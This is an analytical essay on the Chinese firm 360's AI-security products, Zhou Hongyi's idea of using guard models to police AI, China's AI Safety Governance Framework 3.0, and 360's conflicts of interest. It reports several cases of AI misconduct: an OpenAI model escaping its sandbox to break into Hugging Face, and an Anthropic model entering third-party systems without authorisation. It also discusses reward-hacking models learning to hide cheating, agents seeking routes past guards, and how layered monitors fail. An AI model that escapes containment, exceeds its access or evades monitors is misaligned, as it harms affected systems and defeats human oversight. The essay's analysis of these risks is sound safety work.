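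They told these companies to continuously monitor their exposure to threats, repair flaws faster, and plan how to isolate their local IT systems. AI might help with the monitoring and repairs, but a company can begin all three without a rival to Mythos.

Repair also limits what both systems can do. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found by May were still unpatched, according to 李, and the Flowise maintainers had fixed five of the 12 they confirmed. Finding flaws 100 times faster protects nobody until someone fixes them, and details of each flaw could leak in the meantime.

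### Can Yitianzhen stop an attack?

Zhou accepts that nobody can find every vulnerability, so Yitianzhen is meant to handle the attacks that get through. Security teams in large organisations receive far more alerts than they can read, and most are harmless. 360 says a swarm of agents works around the clock to find threats, check whether they are real, and coordinate a response.

Suppose a system flags an employee's account for logging in from abroad at 3 a.m. A human analyst might look at it the next morning. An AI agent could check within seconds whether the employee is travelling, what the account has opened and whether other machines show the same pattern. It might then close the alert, or lock the account and cut the machine off from the network. The hours saved could decide whether an attack by another AI succeeds.

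An evaluation of Yitianzhen, like one of a guard model, would need to report the false-alarm rate as well as the share of attacks caught. A false alarm from Yitianzhen could shut down a hospital's server. The evaluation would also need to report how long the system takes to contain an intruder, and how a human team with ordinary automation performs on the same measures.

360 does not appear to have published any of these figures. The September update promised the latest "combat data" on both products but gave numbers only for Tulongfeng. 李 wrote on 8 July, two weeks after the launch, that Yitianzhen was not yet live. Zhou said it would run with essentially nobody on duty, which is a demanding goal for a system with no public record. There is incomplete evidence that 360's AI can find vulnerabilities, but so far only a description of its ability to stop attacks.

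### Defence or deterrence?

A system that finds vulnerabilities can help people repair software or break into it, and Zhou was open about both uses. He argued that China should find and fix its own flaws before anyone else finds them, and 360's plan to serve infrastructure operators first fits that defensive purpose. In the same speech, he called Mythos a cyber nuclear weapon and said China needed an equivalent deterrent. He said such a tool can find unknown flaws in the world's software and infrastructure without the other side knowing what it has found.

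Defence and deterrence conflict. Defence requires 360 to report a flaw so that its maker can repair it, but once everyone has repaired the flaw, it can't be used to retaliate. A country that wants to threaten retaliation has to keep some vulnerabilities secret, including flaws in products its own citizens use. The United States faces the same choice, and Zhou predicted that Washington would turn Mythos into a weapon if it needed to.

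Chinese law makes the concern more specific. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also encourage researchers to report vulnerabilities to state databases, and forbid them to disclose unpublished ones to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules are officially meant to get flaws repaired quickly and stop people from trading in them, but a side effect is that the state can learn of a vulnerability before a fix exists.

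These rules allow 360 to tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, and 360 says it has done so. The confirmations from Flowise show that at least some of its findings reach the people who can fix them. There is no public evidence that 360 has passed Tulongfeng's findings to anyone for use in attacks. But it has not disclosed whom it told about most of the 10,000 vulnerabilities, or when. If 360 published the date it notified each maker, after a fix was available, outsiders could check whether it treats foreign and Chinese software the same way.

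## Who in China shares the idea, and what are the objections?

Zhou easily finds audiences for his views. In the first half of September 2026 he spoke at a cybersecurity forum in Tianjin, appeared in a programme on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and addressed an international public-security forum in Lianyungang.

China's public-security and foreign ministries support the Lianyungang forum, and 中金在线 reported that representatives of 139 countries, regions and international organisations attended. In his speech there, Zhou presented 以模治模 as the answer to both AI-driven attacks and AI that breaks its own limits.

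The *Qiushi* programme began with an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. According to 求是网's *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026), an OpenAI model in a security test used a vulnerability to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Some people thought that AI had "awakened", and others that OpenAI had staged the escape for publicity. The programme invited Zhou to give his view. This shows that the Party's media treat him as an expert worth hearing, but it does not mean that they have adopted his remedy.

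### What the official framework recommends

An endorsement in the AI Safety Governance Framework would matter more. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework is not binding, but the law scholar Wen Yuheng said in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with the state broadcaster, that regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

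The preface to TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026) shares much of Zhou's diagnosis. It warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, which is changing the contest between attackers and defenders. It also describes AI's move from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks", and asks whether models that improve themselves will develop beyond what people can foresee and control.

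The framework recommends a broader range of measures than Zhou does. One of its opening principles is to combine technology with management, and it includes separate guidance for those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, as well as an appendix on managing the risks of agents. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes the approach as walking on two legs. The technical measures include security testing, content recognition and traceability, while the management measures include internal company rules and emergency response. A guard model could do some of the content recognition, so the framework is compatible with the weak form of Zhou's claim, that AI helps with security. Its emphasis on management is hard to reconcile with the strong form, that only AI can secure AI.

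Neither the preface nor the announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), mentions 360 or its slogan. The announcement names two drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, and says research institutes and companies also took part. Even if 360 was one of those companies, that would not show that its slogan shaped the framework.

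### Standards, papers and rival firms

Standards provide little evidence either. China issued its national standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, about five weeks before the earliest known use of 以模制模, so it cannot have taken the phrase from Zhou's Tianjin speech. In January 2026 TC260 circulated a draft guide to the secure use of AI. 360 is not among the 22 organisations named as drafters, which include Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group, though the list ends with "and others".

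Other groups have worked on the same problems with no visible link to 360. In September 2025 China Telecom released a white paper on governing the security of agents with Huawei, Ant Group, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and several universities. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025), a news item about the release, does not list 360 among the named partners. The 2024 report by Alibaba Cloud and CAICT also predates Zhou's Chinese slogan.

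The closest match among academic papers is *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Fang Binxing, a prominent Chinese cybersecurity scientist. The team used AI together with human experts to break down real safety incidents into standard "risk label cards", then graded the risks as high, medium or low. In this method AI helps people analyse risk, whereas a guard model decides by itself whether to block a request. The paper therefore supports AI assistance in governance, but it gives human experts a role that Zhou's slogan leaves out.

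Hillstone Networks (山石网科), a rival that sells firewalls and other security products, was among the first members of 360's Shield of Rock alliance, according to 财经网. That is a sign of commercial interest, but it doesn't show that Hillstone agrees with Zhou about guard models, because early access to 360's tools is a good reason to join either way.

The alliance could still help get 360's methods into official standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a separate trade body, told 央视新闻 that industry organisations can bring security firms and their customers together to write group standards, some of which may become industry or national ones. So far, no official body, standard, academic paper or rival firm appears to have credited 360 with the idea of governing AI with AI. More likely, many Chinese organisations arrived at similar ideas independently, because they faced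 the same risks at the same time and using models to check models was an obvious thing to try.

### 360 does not rely on AI alone

The strong form of the claim conflicts with 360's own practice. Pan's three layers include sandboxes and rollback, and the system Zhou outlined in Tianjin includes human controls on agents, the Securities Times reported.

360's retreat from OpenClaw is the clearest case. During the craze for the platform in the first half of 2026, the company promoted its own "secure lobster". By 24 June Zhou had changed course. He told reporters that OpenClaw is unpredictable, partly because it can modify itself, and that this creates a security problem with no solution on a company's internal network, according to 新京报's *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026).

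360 also decided against using OpenClaw in Nami Work (纳米Work), its workplace AI product. 王 reported two reasons in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*. The first was security. Zhou said nobody can foresee which tools an open-ended agent will choose or how it will use them. The second was cost, because such an agent may try one tool after another, or get stuck in a loop, and use tens of millions of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) on a single task. 王 expects business customers to prefer workflow agents, which follow steps the company has set and use only the tools and permissions it has granted.

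In October Zhou went further and told 钛媒体 that keeping OpenClaw inside a company is worse than catching a virus, since antivirus software can at least kill a virus. He said OpenClaw lacked a harness to control it. He also gave companies cautious advice that doesn't require a second model. They should start with staff training and personal productivity tools, leave core production systems alone for the time being, and turn to workflow agents after three to six months.

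If a guard model could make any agent safe, 360 could have put one around OpenClaw and sold the result. Cost also counted against OpenClaw, so the decision isn't a clean test of the idea. But Zhou's main complaint was about security, and he responded by restricting what the agent could do.

The best reply is that restrictions also fail. The OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox, and a separate monitor might have noticed the escape. Restrictions also make agents less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them. These are good reasons to use models and restrictions together, but they don't show that only AI can secure AI.

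### A guard may share the faults of the model it guards

A guard built from a large model has the weaknesses that Zhou attributes to all large models. Wording that an attacker uses to fool the main model may also fool the guard, and a second guard added to watch the first would have the same weaknesses.

360 could answer that its guard was trained differently from the model it protects. According to 中金在线, the company attributes its security results partly to its own base model. Separate training should help, though two developers may still use much of the same public text and produce models that behave similarly. 360 does not appear to have published how often its guard fails on the same attacks as the model it protects, which would help test this answer.

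A guard also has a narrower job than the main agent. A model that can only output "allow" or "block" cannot send an email or delete a file, so an attacker who fools it gets only a wrong verdict and still needs the main agent to carry out the attack. This reply is weaker for a guard that can shut down systems or change permissions, because an attacker who fools it could use those powers against the company.

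The third reply is to use several layers, and how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose a guard misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks. A second guard with the same miss rate would let through only 10 of those 100 if it failed independently of the first. But if half of the 100 exploit a weakness that both guards share, those 50 get past the second guard, along with about five of the others, for a total of about 55. If the second guard is a copy of the first, all 100 get through.

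So the most valuable extra layer is usually one that works differently from the others, such as a rule that a person must approve any change of bank details. That rule can also fail, for example when a tired employee approves everything, but an attacker has to exploit that weakness separately. The chain of AIs guarding other AIs can also end with such a rule, because a fixed permission does not need another AI to interpret it.

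Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, told CCTV News (央视新闻) that China urgently needs regular professional testing of how well safety guardrails work. Wang was talking about the whole industry, but 360's guards need such testing too.

### Guards do not change how developers train models

Zhou attributes loss of control mainly to training that rewards results and so can reward cheating. A guard that monitors the finished model doesn't change those rewards. If he is right that a strong goal overrides a model's moral instructions, the guard may become one more obstacle to the agent's goal. A capable agent blocked from one forbidden route could look for another that the guard doesn't recognise.

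A customer usually has no choice but to treat the symptoms. A bank that downloads an open model did not design its training and may lack the money or skill to redo it. The bank can still decide what the model is allowed to do and who checks its actions, so a guard is better for it than waiting for developers to remove the cause.

Zhou's original 2023 idea did more than treat symptoms, because the small specialised model was meant to help train the large one as well as monitor it. In September 2026, 360 again described 以模治模 as covering training, everyday use and operations, according to 钛媒体's *全球AI大厂呼吁前沿模型“限速”，360：建议引入独立第三方攻防*. The article does not explain what 360 would do during training.

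A guard could examine how a model completed each task and withhold the reward when it cheated. This would address the cause more directly, but training would reward any cheating that the guard missed, so over many rounds the model might learn to hide its cheating rather than stop. The developer would need a different guard, kept out of training, to find out which had happened.

Guards can at least supply evidence of cheating. If logs show an agent repeatedly copying answers from another folder, the developer can change the task or the reward. Whether the cheating stops then depends on the developer, which may not be the company running the guard. The TC260 framework covers model development in separate guidance, and buying guard software does not replace following it.

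### 360 would be testing for problems that it sells cures for

360 has a commercial interest in concluding that AI is needed to guard AI. This conflict of interest grew in September 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. According to a 14 September report by 钛媒体, 360 replied that a slowdown would only gain time and that safety cannot depend on developers auditing themselves. It recommended independent third-party testing and offered its own experience in attack and defence as part of the solution, citing the number of vulnerabilities Tulongfeng had found.

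The case for outside testing is strong. According to the same report, an Anthropic model entered third-party systems without authorisation, and the company's own checks missed it for seven months. A developer that checks its own models has obvious reasons to be lenient, though an outside tester might not have caught the intrusion sooner.

360 may be independent of the developer, but it still has its own commercial interests. The more problems its tests find, the more guards it can sell. Zhou also told 钛媒体 that 360 has chosen agent platforms and AI security as its two battlegrounds, so it would sometimes be testing its competitors' products. 360 is also under commercial pressure. Zhou told reporters in June that outsiders entering the industry, rather than familiar rivals, will probably be what finally kills companies like 360. 王 took this to refer to Mythos. 360 could try to survive by setting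 the terms on which others secure their AI.

The reply is that most of the expertise in this field is in companies with something to sell, and that some of their findings can be checked whatever their motives. When 360 reports a vulnerability with a working demonstration, the software's maker can reproduce it, as Flowise's maintainers did. If 360 certified a model as safe because a customer had installed Large Model Guard, the claim would be harder to check, because an outsider would need the test set and the full results.

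The official approach offers a partial remedy. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央视新闻 that companies' self-assessments should be combined with third-party verification and checks by regulators. 360 could reasonably do the third-party verification if it did not sell guards to the companies it tested and if regulators re-examined a sample of its work. Its offer is probably realistic only for models used in China, since an American developer is unlikely to open its systems to a Chinese company that the United States has sanctioned.

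### Are the alarms an American ploy?

Some people in China would reject the argument's premise because they regard AI safety alarms as an American trick. Zhou described this view to 钛媒体 in October without naming anyone who holds it. Its supporters call the alarms "Star Wars 2.0", after the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s, which in a popular account lured the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. They think China should ignore the warnings and press ahead. In a more extreme version of this view, American companies have spent more on AI than they can earn back and need safety as a scapegoat.

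Zhou accepts much of this. He thinks American companies exaggerate some incidents for publicity, and he joked that a company is now embarrassed to claim human-level AI unless one of its models has gone out of control or hacked something. He said they shout for the brakes while pressing the accelerator. He also suspects they want strict rules to keep latecomers out, much as nuclear powers favour non-proliferation, and tougher sanctions to slow China's open models.

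But he said that AI safety is a real problem, even though the American motives are certainly complicated and the incidents are less mysterious than the companies make them sound. He admitted that outsiders can only infer what happened from news reports, papers and their own experiments. He still recommended preparing for a capable enemy, because if AI does learn to improve itself, today's stories could come true within two or three years.

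This answer is sensible, since a company can exaggerate a real danger for selfish reasons. It is also convenient for 360, because dismissing the calls for a slowdown lets Chinese companies keep deploying AI, and taking the danger seriously gives them a reason to buy security.

Other sources give better evidence than Zhou's word that the concern extends beyond the United States. At a meeting in London in April 2026, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin discussed AI-driven attacks with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. In a joint statement, the participants warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese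 policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

The official position is closer to Zhou's than to the sceptics'. In a fuller transcript of Wen's television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen argued for a "dynamic balance" in which security requirements rise and fall with the level of risk. The presenter also raised the American calls for a slowdown, and the transcript puts that exchange under a heading about China's long-standing emphasis on both safety and development. This position is compatible with 360's business of selling security to companies that don't intend to slow down.
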